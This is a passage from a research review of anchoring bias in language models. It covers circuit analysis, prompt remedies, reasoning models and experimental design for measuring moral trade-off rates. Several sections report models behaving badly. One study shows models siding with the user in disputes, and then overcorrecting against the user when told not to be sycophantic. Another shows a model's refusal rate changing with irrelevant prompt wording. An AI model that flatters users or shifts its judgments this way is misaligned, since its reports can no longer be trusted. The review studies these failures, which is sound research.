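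The narrow gap also limits what the good results show, because a number 1.5 times too high is a smaller distraction than a suggestion of 500 injuries to a model that would otherwise say 100. Every question also had a true answer that a model could have learned, and Bose found no anchoring on questions of that kind either. According to Jhang, AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones, across several ways of building them into a prompt.

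### Inside the model

A model's probabilities can shift even when its answer stays the same, as in the dice test with Jev. *Anchors in the Machine* measures such shifts on questions about United Nations membership by replacing a low anchor of 10 with a high anchor of 65 and comparing the probability of each possible number. It averages the numbers, weighted by probability, to get a "soft expected value". Suppose a model gives 54 a 70 percent probability and 40 a 30 percent probability after the low anchor, then 80 and 20 percent after the high one. Its most likely answer is 54 both times, but the expected value rises from 49.8 to 51.2. The method also estimates how much the part of the prompt containing the anchor contributes to each number's probability, which helps separate the anchor's influence from that of the surrounding text.

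Owusu and colleagues looked for the connections that carry the anchor's influence through base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama. They set out to explain the correct answer's lead over the anchor, which is the difference between the model's scores for the two options. Anchors reduced this lead in all four models. A high anchor reduced it by 0.31 in base Llama and by 7.1 in instruction-tuned Qwen. These are changes in log odds, so the first raises the odds of the anchor against the correct answer by about a third, and the second raises them more than a thousandfold.

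Their method is called *attribution patching*. A language model consists of layers of components that pass signals to one another. The researchers ran the anchored prompt and its matched control, and recorded how much the signal on each connection differed between the two. They multiplied that difference by the connection's influence on the final lead to quickly estimate how swapping the signals would change the lead. Then they kept a small set of the highest-ranked connections, called a *circuit*. To test it, they ran the control prompt, left the circuit alone, and replaced the signals everywhere else with those from the anchored run. If the lead stayed close to its control value, the circuit accounted for most of the anchor's effect.

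On a measure of how much of the anchoring effect small circuits recover, where 1 is roughly the maximum, the best method scored between 0.92 and 0.97 in every model when circuits were made of connections. Circuits made of whole components scored 0.71 at most. Anchoring therefore doesn't seem to come from a few "biased" parts that someone could simply remove. The location of the most important connections also differed between model families, starting fairly early in Llama and in the middle and later layers in Qwen. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* had located the effect in relatively shallow layers.

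Within a model, about two thirds of the top 5 percent of connections were the same for low and high anchors, and a circuit found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. This supports treating low and high anchors as two directions of one effect.

Instruction tuning changed the circuits more. Base and tuned versions of a model also shared about two thirds of their top connections, but their circuits were often not interchangeable. For low anchors, the top 5 percent of connections in the base Qwen model recovered 92 percent of the effect. When Owusu and colleagues instead used the top 5 percent from the tuned version, they recovered only 29 percent. A correction that works on one version of a model may therefore fail after further training.

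Analyzing a model's circuits can't settle whether following a number is reasonable. The anchor was always a slot-machine result, so the study doesn't show whether a useful suggestion from an expert would travel along different connections. If both use the same connections, blocking them would make the model ignore good advice as well as slot-machine results. The method also needs a correct answer to compare with the anchor. An exchange rate has no correct answer, so the most common control answer would have to take its place.

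### What this predicts for moral trade-offs

Suppose a model's control answers to the road-safety question range from 10 to 1,000 injuries per death. Both Bayes' rule and the results on certainty suggest that a user's proposal of 500 will have a large effect, because the model has no firm answer without it. Much of that effect could be reasonable, but it would still be a mistake to report the resulting figure as the model's own valuation.

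The effect of an incidental anchor is harder to predict. Owusu and Feldman found that low certainty made small models more susceptible even to slot-machine numbers, but the anchor was always one of the nine possible answers, which may have made it easier to choose. Jev's certainty about how long a shoplifter's sentence should be was very low, but a dice throw hardly changed its answer. Jhang's results suggest that the newest large models are also unaffected by a number labelled as random, at least when the question is factual.

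Another of Jhang's experiments offers some evidence on questions of judgment. The models estimated how likely it was that one of two options was better for someone in 32 everyday decisions, such as choosing software settings or insurance. In some versions, the prompt called one option the current state or the default and said that chance had decided which. Moving these labels from one option to the other changed the average estimate by less than 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the prompt said instead that an independent adviser had reviewed the person's circumstances and recommended one of the options, the estimate moved by at least 5 points in every model. So these models seem to distinguish between chance and advice even when no fact settles the question. However, the experiment tested labels rather than numbers, and its decisions had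 lower stakes than life-and-death dilemmas.

Anchors may have much less effect on answers to some moral questions. Developers train models to take firm positions on certain topics, and a model might say in 98 of 100 runs that a death in one country matters exactly as much as a death in another. If the results on certainty carry over to moral questions, an anchor would barely move that answer. The same model could be less certain when choosing between 10 lives in one country and 15 in the other, so its revealed rate might still shift. Researchers could test whether certainty reduces the effect by measuring the anchoring index for many dilemmas and checking whether it is lower where the control answers agree more.

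A model that refuses to put a number on a death has no stated rate for an anchor to shift, but its choices may not be equally stable. Refusals can also depend on details that seem unrelated to the question. When Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of two groups, it refused in 24 percent of runs with one version of the prompt. Adding a sentence that described the model as warm and cooperative reduced this to 2.5 percent. An anchor could likewise change whether a model answers.

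The number of answer options may matter as much as the model's certainty. Owusu and colleagues repeated their test with two to nine options. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model with nine options, low anchors lowered the estimate and high anchors raised it for 66 percent of questions. With two options, both anchors had the expected effect for only 2 percent of questions. On average, the estimates moved away from the anchor, by 11 percent of the range after a low anchor and 42 percent after a high one. The base Llama model behaved almost the same with two options as with nine. Exchange-rate studies that use price ladders or pairwise choices nearly always offer two options. The anchor could be one of the options in this test, which is usually not the case in those studies. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that an anchor will move a revealed rate in the same direction as a stated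 one.

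## Whether instructions and warnings reduce the effect

When an irrelevant number shifts a model's answer, the simplest remedy to try is an extra sentence in the prompt. A researcher can tell the model to ignore the number, warn it about anchoring, ask it to think again, or add a second number on the other side of the likely answer. A fair test also requires adding the same sentence to a control prompt with no anchor, because an instruction can change answers by itself. If it happens to lower them, it will seem to correct for a high anchor even if the anchor's effect is unchanged.

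### Orders to ignore the number

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested several remedies on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both since superseded. They used 62 questions from Play the Future, a game in which people predict things like share prices and the weather. Every prompt contained a reference hint, such as last Sunday's temperature in Ottawa (68°F). The anchored versions added a second hint, for example that someone from the game had predicted 60°F, or 76°F in another version. Each model answered each version 30 times. GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 in an earlier study that asked people the same questions.

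Lou and Sun tried the remedies on the 12 questions in which the second hint was an expert's prediction, because anchoring was most consistent there. One prompt told the model that the hints included an expert's answer and added "please ignore it when you are answering the question". The others asked the model to state its principles first, to reflect on its answer and correct it, or to think step by step. With almost every prompt, the answers after the high and low predictions still differed significantly. That alone doesn't rule out a partial improvement, but their published averages also show how large the differences were:

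| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Ignore the expert | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| State principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Reflect and correct | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Think step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |

*Gap between the average answers after the two predictions, divided by the gap between the predictions, averaged over the 12 questions.*

No remedy lowered either model's figure by more than about 0.01, and most raised it. On one question, the two predictions differed by 8, and each model's two average answers still differed by exactly 8 after it was told to ignore the predictions.

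This test didn't isolate the effect of telling the model to ignore the prediction. In the prompt they published for it, Lou and Sun also asked for principles, so the third row of the table is probably a better comparison than the first. They told the model to base its guess on the information provided, too, and that included the prediction it was supposed to ignore. They cite an earlier study of five financial questions by Jeremy Nguyen, in which telling models to ignore the previous conversation didn't consistently help either.

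Telling a model to ignore a number may stop the number's size from affecting the answer, even though its presence still does. Kapetanovic and colleagues found this when they had GPT-4.1 grade one summary from 0 to 5, with and without a record of an earlier failing score. When they added an instruction to "disregard any prior scores, attempt numbers, or revision metadata", the new grade no longer rose with the earlier score. But the record still lowered the average grade by 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the instruction.

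The same experiment shows why a remedy should also be tested on prompts without the anchor. The instruction raised the average grade from 4.25 to 4.50 when the prompt had no record. With both the instruction and the record, the average was 4.04. Comparing 4.04 only with the original 4.25 would suggest that the instruction had halved the record's effect, when it had only raised grades both with and without the record.

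The instruction worked better on a classification task. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing messages into three categories, and some prompts included a wrong label from an earlier stage. Without the instruction, the wrong label cut accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. With it, accuracy was 74.4 percent whether or not the label was there, although the confidence interval allows for a loss of up to 5 points. On the separate set of 222 messages that an earlier model had misclassified, the wrong label reduced the share GPT-4.1 corrected from 29.7 to 22.5 percent, even with the instruction.

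### Warnings that name the bias

Warnings have mostly failed to reduce anchoring in people. *Anchoring effect* describes experiments from 1996 in which Wilson and colleagues told participants to correct for the anchor and told them which way it would pull their answers. Neither these warnings nor a prize for the best estimate weakened the effect.

The evidence on language models is mixed. Bose found that telling gpt-oss-120B it was in a study of anchoring left the effect as large as before. But Kapetanovic and colleagues cite *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) as evidence that making models aware of their biases is effective. That work covered six biases, so its overall conclusion may not hold for anchoring.

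A warning doesn't specify how far the model should correct. If a user suggests 500 injuries and the prompt warns that this may raise the model's answer, the model still has to estimate what it would have answered without the 500, and it can easily correct too far.

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found this kind of overcorrection with a different bias, favouring the user. They gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over when to wash the dishes. Every prompt gave both sides of the story, and the researchers varied which side was the user's. They compared the log odds that the model would side with a given party when that party was the user and when it was the opponent. For GPT-4.1, being the user raised the log odds by 9.3 on average. When the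 prompt told the model not to be "sycophantic or biased in my favor", being the user lowered them by 5.9. Qwen favoured the user heavily under every instruction.

A warning about a high anchor could push an exchange rate below its control value. A researcher who tested only the high anchor might report the lower rate as evidence that the warning worked.

### Asking the model to think again

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* compares a wider range of remedies. Its dataset, SynAnchors, has 60 questions that use a suggested anchor and 40 that use an incidental one, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. The researchers drafted the questions with DeepSeek-R1, then filtered them by hand and looked up reference answers.

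They counted a question with a suggested anchor as anchored if the high-anchor and low-anchor answers differed significantly and the absolute value of the anchoring index was above 0.4, so a shift away from the anchor could also count. Across questions with suggested and incidental anchors, the share that counted as anchored ranged from 22 percent for Qwen3-235B-A22B, a reasoning model, to about 60 percent for the smallest of the 11 models. For GPT-4o, the share was 37 percent with suggested anchors and 13 percent with incidental ones.

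For incidental anchors, they instead measured the average percentage difference between answers with and without the unrelated statement. This measure doesn't show whether the answers moved towards the number, and it is above zero for any model whose answers vary. If a model answers 100 half the time and 150 the other half, with or without the statement, the average difference is about 21 percent, just over their threshold of 20 percent. They also required the difference to be statistically significant, which should exclude most cases like this.

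The remedies were tested on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first four remedies in the table change the conversation, and the others change the model's training or how it picks its next word.

| Remedy | Llama, suggested | Llama, incidental | Qwen, suggested | Qwen, incidental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 29.0 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| Think carefully | 38.3 | 34.3 | 46.7 | 37.5 |
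| Background fact | 43.3 | 62.2 | 38.3 | 42.5 |
| Rethink the answer | 36.7 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 37.5 |
| Set own criteria first | 19.0 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 50.0 |
| Training on unanchored conversations | 38.3 | 25.0 | 43.3 | 27.5 |
| Contrast with a low layer | 36.7 | 38.9 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| Contrast with a high layer | 38.3 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 35.0 |

*Percentage of questions that counted as anchored.*

Asking the models to think carefully barely changed the effect of suggested anchors. With the same anchors, asking them to rethink an answer they had already given made little difference to Llama and raised Qwen's share from 43 to 55 percent. The request to rethink gives the model no new information, and the anchor and the first answer are both still in the conversation. The background facts may have backfired because some of them contained numbers that could themselves act as anchors. For instance, a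 question about plastic packaging came with the fact that the UK has about 27.8 million households.

The most successful prompt asked the model to set its own criteria before accepting any reference value, and to consider how it would judge the question without one. The model had up to 128 tokens to do this and then answered again. With suggested anchors, the number of anchored questions fell from 23 to about 11 for Llama and from 26 to about 20 for Qwen. With incidental anchors, the number rose for both models, and Qwen's went from 14 to 20 out of 40. Perhaps discussing reference values draws the model's attention to a slot-machine result it would otherwise have ignored. The different measure for incidental anchors could also explain the rise, because an extra round of thought might change the answer for reasons unrelated to the anchor.

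Training was the only remedy that lowered the incidental share for both models. The effect may be larger than the table shows, because the researchers retested only the questions they had not used in training and kept the original results for the rest.

The researchers tried setting criteria first because they thought anchoring was a shallow effect that later thought can dilute. They had looked for the effect inside Llama using ten questions that counted as anchored. They added noise to the model's input for the anchor and other important words. Then they restored the original signal for one word at one layer and measured how much of the model's original prediction came back. With suggested anchors, restoring the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" helped recover the prediction only before the middle layers.

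This shows that Llama takes in the number early, but it doesn't show that the influence is superficial. Restoring the anchor at a late layer may do nothing because the model has already copied information about it to later words in the prompt. The most important layers also varied between model families in the later study by Owusu and colleagues, so a remedy aimed at the early layers of one model might not work in another.

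### Reasons against the number

People resist an anchor better when they have to argue against it. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) tested this on 60 experienced car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter brought each of them a ten-year-old Opel Kadett and asked what it was worth. He told some that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 German marks, and others about 5,000. An independent expert had valued it at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. Half of the participants had to list reasons why the experimenter's figure was wrong before giving their estimates, and the figure influenced them less than it influenced the other half.

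Their explanation is that comparing a car's value with a price of 5,000 marks brings to mind facts that make the price plausible, such as the car's good condition, and these are then the easiest to recall when making an estimate. Listing reasons against the price brings opposing facts to mind as well. They describe a similar result from an experiment by Chapman and Johnson, who used digits from people's social security numbers as anchors and asked them how likely a Republican was to win the next presidential election. The anchor affected people who first gave a reason for the answer it implied, or no reason at all, but had no significant effect on those who first gave a reason against that answer.

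For the road-safety question, the equivalent instruction would be to list reasons why 500 injuries might be too many. Unlike a general warning, it specifies a figure and a direction. It could also work on a language model simply by indicating that it's acceptable to disagree with the user. Mussweiler and colleagues designed their experiment to test the same possibility for mechanics, who might not have wanted to insult a customer.

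Reasons against an anchor can also shift an estimate on their own. In a second experiment, Mussweiler and colleagues found that the effects of the anchor and of the opposing reasons were additive. So the reasons seem to offset the anchor's effect and may not prevent it. Too many reasons why 500 is too high could push the answer below the control value of 100, and a language model can produce such reasons on demand, whether or not they are good.

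### A second number on the other side

A second number can also offset the first. *Anchoring and Adjustment*, an essay on human judgment, advises people to think briefly of an anchor that is clearly wrong in the opposite direction. Lou and Sun did this for GPT-4 by putting both expert predictions in the same prompt. On the eight of 12 questions where one prediction was above the control answer and the other below it, GPT-4's answers were close to the control answers. For example, its average answer to one question was 3,078 both with no predictions and with two, but 2,695 or 3,738 when it was given only one prediction and reasoned step by step.

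Lou and Sun conclude that giving a model hints from several angles reduces anchoring. But their other four questions suggest that the model was often just averaging:

| Control answer | One prediction | The other prediction | Both predictions | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 234,700 | 381,525 | 522,600 | 453,543 | 452,063 |
| 4,206,205 | 5,307,623 | 6,230,228 | 5,692,238 | 5,768,926 |
| 16 | 19.5 | 22.8 | 22 | 21.1 |
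| 6 | 9 | 11.7 | 10 | 10.4 |

*GPT-4's average answers. The midpoint is halfway between its answers after each prediction alone.*

In these questions, each prediction alone moved the answer in the same direction. When GPT-4 was given both, it answered close to their midpoint and far from the control. Averaging would also explain many of the apparent successes. In the Ottawa question, for example, the midpoint of the two predictions, 60°F and 76°F, is 68°F, the same as the reference temperature.

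Exchange rates are ratios, so the relevant midpoint is probably the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two anchors multiplied together. Suppose the model gives both anchors equal weight on a log scale. Its answer is then

$$R = C\left(\frac{G}{C}\right)^{w}, \qquad G = \sqrt{A_1A_2}$$

Here $C$ is the control answer, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the anchors, and $w$ is their combined weight. Anchors of 20 and 500 have a geometric mean of 100, so if the control answer is also 100, the formula gives 100 whatever the weight. The remedy would then appear to work perfectly even if the model relied only on the anchors.

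Anchors of 200 and 5,000 are also 25-fold apart, but their geometric mean is 1,000. With a combined weight of 0.34, they move the answer from 100 to $100 \times 10^{0.34}$, or about 219. An anchor of 200 alone, with the same weight, would give about 127, so adding the second anchor increases the distortion. A researcher can use this pair to tell the two explanations apart, because a model that has stopped relying on the anchors will still answer 100.

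Even the pair of 20 and 500 works only if the model averages on a log scale. Their ordinary average is 260, which would pull the model's answer upwards. A model might also discount 5,000 for being so far from its own answer, as the models in the T-shirt experiment did with extreme prices.

The bigger problem is that choosing a balancing number requires knowing the control answer. To offset a suggestion of 500 when the control answer is 100, the second number has to be $100^2/500$, or 20. A researcher who already knows the control answer can report it without using a second number.

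Two conflicting predictions may also have led GPT-4 to rely on the reference fact in Lou and Sun's prompts. Its answer of exactly 3,078 fits this explanation better than averaging, since the midpoint of its two single-prediction answers was about 3,216. Prompts about injuries and deaths usually contain no reference fact for the model to rely on.

### Why ignoring a number differs from removing it

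A model that is told to ignore a number still processes it, which it would not if the number were removed from the prompt. To obey the instruction, the model has to work out how it would have answered without the number. Christian and Mazor tested whether models can disregard race and gender in this way, using 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They wrote eight versions of each decision that varied these details, plus a blinded version that mentioned neither.

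Without any instruction about race and gender, mentioning them moved the log odds of "yes" away from the blinded answer by an average of 1.3 for Qwen and 3.9 for GPT-4.1, in either direction. An instruction to "IGNORE all gender and race information" increased this shift to 2.5 for Qwen and 4.6 for GPT-4.1. Asking what the model would have decided if it hadn't known these details increased it further, to 5.5 and 9.2.

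These instructions reduced some of the average differences between demographic groups, so they could look helpful in a study that compared only groups. But they also made the models more likely to approve people in general. Similarly, an instruction to ignore anchors might bring the high-anchor and low-anchor answers closer together while moving both away from the control answer. The overall anchoring index would fall, but the exchange rate would still be wrong.

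Deleting the information within the same conversation didn't solve the problem. Christian and Mazor put a correctly blinded version of the decision in the model's side of the conversation, then told the model to think only about that version. The differences between groups were no longer significant, but the answers were still 3.8 (Qwen) and 7.3 (GPT-4.1) away from the truly blinded ones.

Sending the blinded version to a fresh copy of the model worked much better. When the original model received the copy's answer, it usually adopted it, and its answers were then closer to the blinded ones than with any other remedy or with none. The models usually did not take this step on their own. When they had a tool for consulting a fresh copy and an instruction to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool in 30 percent of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24 percent. They also made mistakes in removing the information,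 and with the same instruction, a third of the prompts that GPT-4.1 wrote for its copy still contained gendered pronouns.

When a study measures an exchange rate, the control condition is the blinded prompt, which omits the anchor. A researcher who wrote the prompt can leave the room number out. If the number is in a user's message, a model can remove it in one conversation and answer the question in a new one. Someone then needs to check that the anchor is gone and the quantities being traded are still there. The sentence around the number may also have to go, since an earlier verdict can influence a model even without a figure. If the number came from someone who knows the subject, removing it discards useful evidence, so the researcher can report the answers with and without it.

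### Remedies tried on trade-off questions

SynAnchors includes some willingness-to-pay questions. One asks how much the model would pay for a cinema ticket, after asking whether the amount is higher or lower than an anchor of $12.13 or $21.22. The researchers tested their remedies on these questions together with the factual ones and did not publish separate results, so it is unclear whether setting criteria first helps with prices or only with facts that the model can partly work out.

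Kraishan tried having models restate the anchor before they allocated a manager's budget. Budget questions like this have no single correct answer either, but they don't trade one good for another. The decisions Christian and Mazor tested are closer to moral dilemmas, and the collection they adapted includes one about who should get priority for a kidney transplant. But they asked models to ignore a person's race or gender, or which side the user was on, not a number. None of these experiments measured a moral exchange rate with and without a remedy.

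## Whether explicit reasoning reduces the effect

Psychologists often attribute anchoring to fast, intuitive judgment, which slower thought is supposed to correct. If a language model's reasoning before it answers works like slower thought, it should weaken the effect of an anchor. Researchers have tested this by asking an ordinary model to work step by step, comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one, and varying how much the same model reasons.

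These comparisons answer different questions. A step-by-step prompt changes the wording as well as the amount of reasoning. A reasoning model is trained differently from an ordinary one, which could change its answers even when it reasons very little. Varying the amount of reasoning within one model, with the same prompt, avoids both problems. Jhang contrasts two reports of weaker anchoring in reasoning models with Lou and Sun's finding that anchoring persisted in GPT-4 and GPT-4o when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. These findings could all be right, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o are not reasoning models.

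All the evidence comes from ratings, prices, factual estimates and managerial decisions, not from moral exchange rates.

### Asking an ordinary model for steps

Shalankin (2026), in *Don't Look at the Numbers*, tested six small models that accept images as well as text. Shalankin printed a sentence such as "Rate this image as 8/10" on 700 street photographs, using six numbers from 0 to 10, and asked the models to score each photograph's visual appeal on the same scale. Three of the models answered both a direct prompt and one that told them to analyse the image step by step first. The printed sentence significantly changed the scores in all 36 combinations of these three models, the two prompts and the six numbers.

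Asking for steps did make the scores less sensitive to the experimental set-up. On photographs with no printed text, changing the set-up moved the average score by 0.70 points with the direct prompt, but by only 0.03 points (from 4.90 to 4.93) with the step-by-step prompt. Answers can therefore become steadier while an anchor still influences them.

The printed sentence was also an instruction, so some models may simply have obeyed it. Shalankin tested three models with photographs that showed only a bare score, such as "8/10", and the number had no significant effect on one of them.

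Written reasoning can strengthen a different distortion, the tendency to favour an option because of its position in the list. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that when the prompt asked four small models to explain their reasoning first, this tendency grew in three of them and changed direction in the fourth. Presenting the options in both orders is therefore still necessary.

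### Reasoning models as buyers

Takenami and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones in simulated price negotiations. One model played the seller and another the buyer, each with its own target price. They bargained twice over each of 161 products from a dataset of online sales, with randomly assigned personalities and at most 20 messages.

The baseline prompts didn't mention anchoring. In the anchored condition, the seller's prompt included an explanation of the anchoring effect and an instruction to "make an initial offer higher than the target price", but didn't specify how much higher. A third condition added a warning to the buyer about this tactic, with advice to keep its own target in mind, make a low counter-offer, and ask the seller to justify the price.

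Takenami and colleagues scored each deal from the buyer's side with

$$u(p) = \frac{p_{\max}-p}{p_{\max}-p_{\text{target}}}$$

Here $p$ is the agreed price and $p_{\text{target}}$ is the buyer's target. The researchers set $p_{\max}$, a notional maximum that they gave to neither model, 70 percent of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. For an apartment with targets of $1,530 and $2,550, the maximum is $2,244. A deal at $2,150 scores 0.13, and one at $2,450 scores −0.29. The researchers measured susceptibility as the fall in the buyer's score between the baseline and the anchored condition. A fall of 0.1 means the price rose by 7 percent of the gap between the two targets.

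When the same ordinary model played both sides, the seller's tactic lowered the buyer's score by between 0.37 (GPT-4o) and 0.63 (Llama 3). A warning to the buyer recovered only 0.06 to 0.20 of this. Each model also filled in a satisfaction questionnaire afterwards. The GPT-4o buyers paid more in the anchored condition but rated the process slightly higher on average (5.42 out of 7, compared with 5.30). The researchers suggest that talking the seller down from a high price looked like a success.

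To test the effect of reasoning, the study paired each seller model with two buyers, one of which was a reasoning model. GPT-4o sold to GPT-4o and to OpenAI's reasoning model o1, while Qwen2.5 sold to Qwen2.5 and to QwQ, a reasoning model developed from it. Newer models have since replaced all four.

| Buyer | Baseline score | Fall, not warned | Fall, warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
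| o1 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. The results for QwQ fit that conclusion, since its score fell significantly less than Qwen2.5's with or without the warning. The results for o1 fit less well, because without the warning the tactic lowered its score as much as GPT-4o's, and o1 did better only when the prompt included the warning. The warning also contained bargaining advice, so o1 may just have followed that advice more effectively.

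A model can get a better price without being more resistant to the anchor. In one negotiation over the apartment, the seller opened at $2,850 and the prompt warned the buyer. GPT-4o agreed to pay $2,400, and o1 got the price down to $1,950. Across 50 pairs of negotiations with the same opening price, o1 got the lower price in 35. But o1 was already 0.25 ahead of GPT-4o in the baseline, so it would probably have got the lower price in most pairs anyway.

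The instruction to the seller may also have changed more than the opening price. In an example with GPT-4o on both sides, the seller opened $200 higher in the anchored condition than in the baseline ($2,750 versus $2,550), but the final price was $300 higher ($2,450 versus $2,150) because the seller also made smaller concessions. Some of the measured effect could therefore come from tougher bargaining. An opening offer also carries some information about what a seller will accept, so a buyer may be right to give it some weight.

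The scores are also noisy. For a stool with targets of $13 and $15, one dollar changes the score by 0.71. The extra training that turned Qwen2.5 into QwQ could also have changed how the model negotiates in other ways, so even this closely matched pair doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

### More reasoning in the same model

Kraishan varied the amount of reasoning directly. The study used 30 short scenarios about managerial decisions from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. Seven models from four families answered each version ten times, for 12,350 calls. Every family had a comparison without reasoning. For GPT-5.1, this was the same model with reasoning switched off.

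Kraishan requested ceilings of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens and recorded how many tokens each call actually used. The two differed considerably:

| Model | Ceiling 0 | Ceiling 1,024 | Ceiling 4,096 | Ceiling 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 (reasoning version) | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

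*Average reasoning tokens used per call.*

Claude never reached the higher ceilings. The service that passed requests to the models converted GPT-5.1's three positive ceilings into a single level of effort, so GPT-5.1 wrote the equivalent of a short paragraph each time. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even when the ceiling was zero, and Kraishan excluded those runs from the analysis. With the ceiling at 1,024, DeepSeek-R1 exceeded it in 79 percent of calls. Reporting only the requested ceilings would therefore have implied an eightfold increase in reasoning that did not occur.

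Kraishan found no reliable benefit from reasoning. Across all six biases, the reasoning models' answers shifted 0.031 of the scale more than their counterparts' did, with a 95 percent interval from −0.010 to 0.074. Within each model, the size of the shift didn't reliably fall as the number of tokens rose.

These pooled results provide little evidence about anchoring, which accounts for only five of the 30 scenarios. They measure the size of a shift regardless of its direction, and the largest shifts came from the scenarios about loss aversion and framing. There, the models moved in the opposite direction from people, by an average of 0.586 of the scale for loss aversion and 0.336 for framing.

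On the five anchoring scenarios, the anchor moved answers towards itself by an average of 0.163 of the scale. The published 95 percent interval, 0.111 to 0.215, comes from resampling just five scenarios, which tends to make an interval too narrow. Kraishan also reports a *t* statistic, which implies a wider interval of about 0.07 to 0.25. Both intervals are entirely above zero, so the models clearly showed anchoring.

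Kraishan tested the effect of more reasoning on anchoring alone and again found no significant trend, but a test with five scenarios could easily miss a moderate reduction. The averages for individual models weakly suggest one. Qwen3's reasoning version had the smallest anchoring effect of the seven models (0.11), and Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning had the largest (0.20), so in both families the version with reasoning was less affected. Nobody has tested whether these differences are more than chance, but they conflict with the pooled result.

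The study is also limited by its narrow range of reasoning lengths. DeepSeek-R1's average reasoning length rose by only 4 percent between the lowest and highest token ceilings in the analysis. Individual combinations of scenario and setting ranged from about 700 to 2,800 tokens, but much of that variation must come from differences between scenarios. Claude and GPT-5.1 provide the cleanest comparison because they could answer with no reasoning. The study can't show what would happen with tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

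In Jhang's experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash deferred less to a supposedly reliable source when it reasoned more, though Jhang didn't formally test the difference. But the questions were factual, so extra reasoning may have helped the model recall the right answer. Reasoning can't help in that way when the question is how many injuries equal one death.

### Restating the number

Kraishan also tested a simpler remedy on the anchoring scenarios by instructing the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. The average shift fell by 0.015, from 0.163 to about 0.148. It fell in all five scenarios, by 0.004 to 0.036, and in five of the seven models. With scenarios as the unit of analysis, the reduction was not statistically significant (p = .057), and the 95 percent interval ranged from a reduction of about 0.031 to an increase of 0.001.

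Even if the reduction is real, more than 90 percent of the anchoring effect remained. Kraishan contrasts this reduction with the lack of any benefit from extra reasoning and suggests that a targeted instruction is more worthwhile. But neither effect was significant, and Kraishan did not compare the two directly. The control prompt also lacked the instruction to restate numbers, so the smaller shift may not mean weaker anchoring.

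### Why the findings differ

In the negotiation task, every buyer's prompt included a target price, so a model that reasoned for longer could return to that figure and argue from it. The managerial scenarios contained no numbers apart from the anchor, so a model could reason at length about a marketing budget without finding any basis for choosing 50 percent over 70. A dilemma about injuries and deaths is more like the budget question than the negotiation, unless the prompt supplies something like official compensation figures.

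The anchors also came from different sources. A seller has an obvious reason to exaggerate an opening price, and reasoning may help a model take that into account. Kraishan's scenarios put the anchor in a neutral question, which gives a model no similar reason to distrust it.

Differences between models and in the amount of reasoning may also explain some of the disagreement. Takenami and colleagues ran o1 at its highest effort setting, while GPT-5.1 averaged fewer than 120 reasoning tokens in Kraishan's study. The least susceptible model in the SynAnchors tests was a reasoning model, but the models tested also differed in size and training.

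Finally, the studies measured different things. A buyer's score depends on the whole conversation, including how the seller responds to each counter-offer, while Kraishan's score is the shift in a single answer. A reasoning model could therefore reduce its score as a buyer by bargaining harder and still show the usual shift in a single answer.

### Telling a new level from weaker anchoring

Reasoning can change an exchange rate without making it less dependent on an anchor. When Alexander and Kling let two models reason before naming a maximum tax, the answers rose 2.8-fold and 2.3-fold, although no anchor had changed. To test whether reasoning also affects anchoring, a researcher has to use a *2 × 2 design* with low and high anchors, each with and without reasoning. Adding a control prompt with no anchor, also run with and without reasoning, shows how reasoning changes the rate in the absence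 of an anchor.

Here are invented answers to the question of how many injuries prevented equal one death prevented:

| Condition | No anchor | Anchor of 20 | Anchor of 500 | Log anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 100 | 60 | 180 | 0.34 |
| With reasoning, if only the level changes | 250 | 150 | 450 | 0.34 |
| With reasoning, if only the anchoring changes | 100 | 90 | 120 | 0.09 |

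In the middle row, reasoning multiplies every answer by 2.5, and the high anchor still produces three times as many injuries as the low one. In the bottom row, the unanchored answer stays at 100 while the gap between the anchored answers shrinks. The effect of reasoning on anchoring is the difference between the two indices:

$$\Delta = \frac{\ln(R_{\text{on,high}}/R_{\text{on,low}})-\ln(R_{\text{off,high}}/R_{\text{off,low}})}{\ln(A_{\text{high}}/A_{\text{low}})}$$

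$R$ is the median answer, with reasoning on or off, and $A$ is the anchor. The result is 0 for the middle row and −0.25 for the bottom row.

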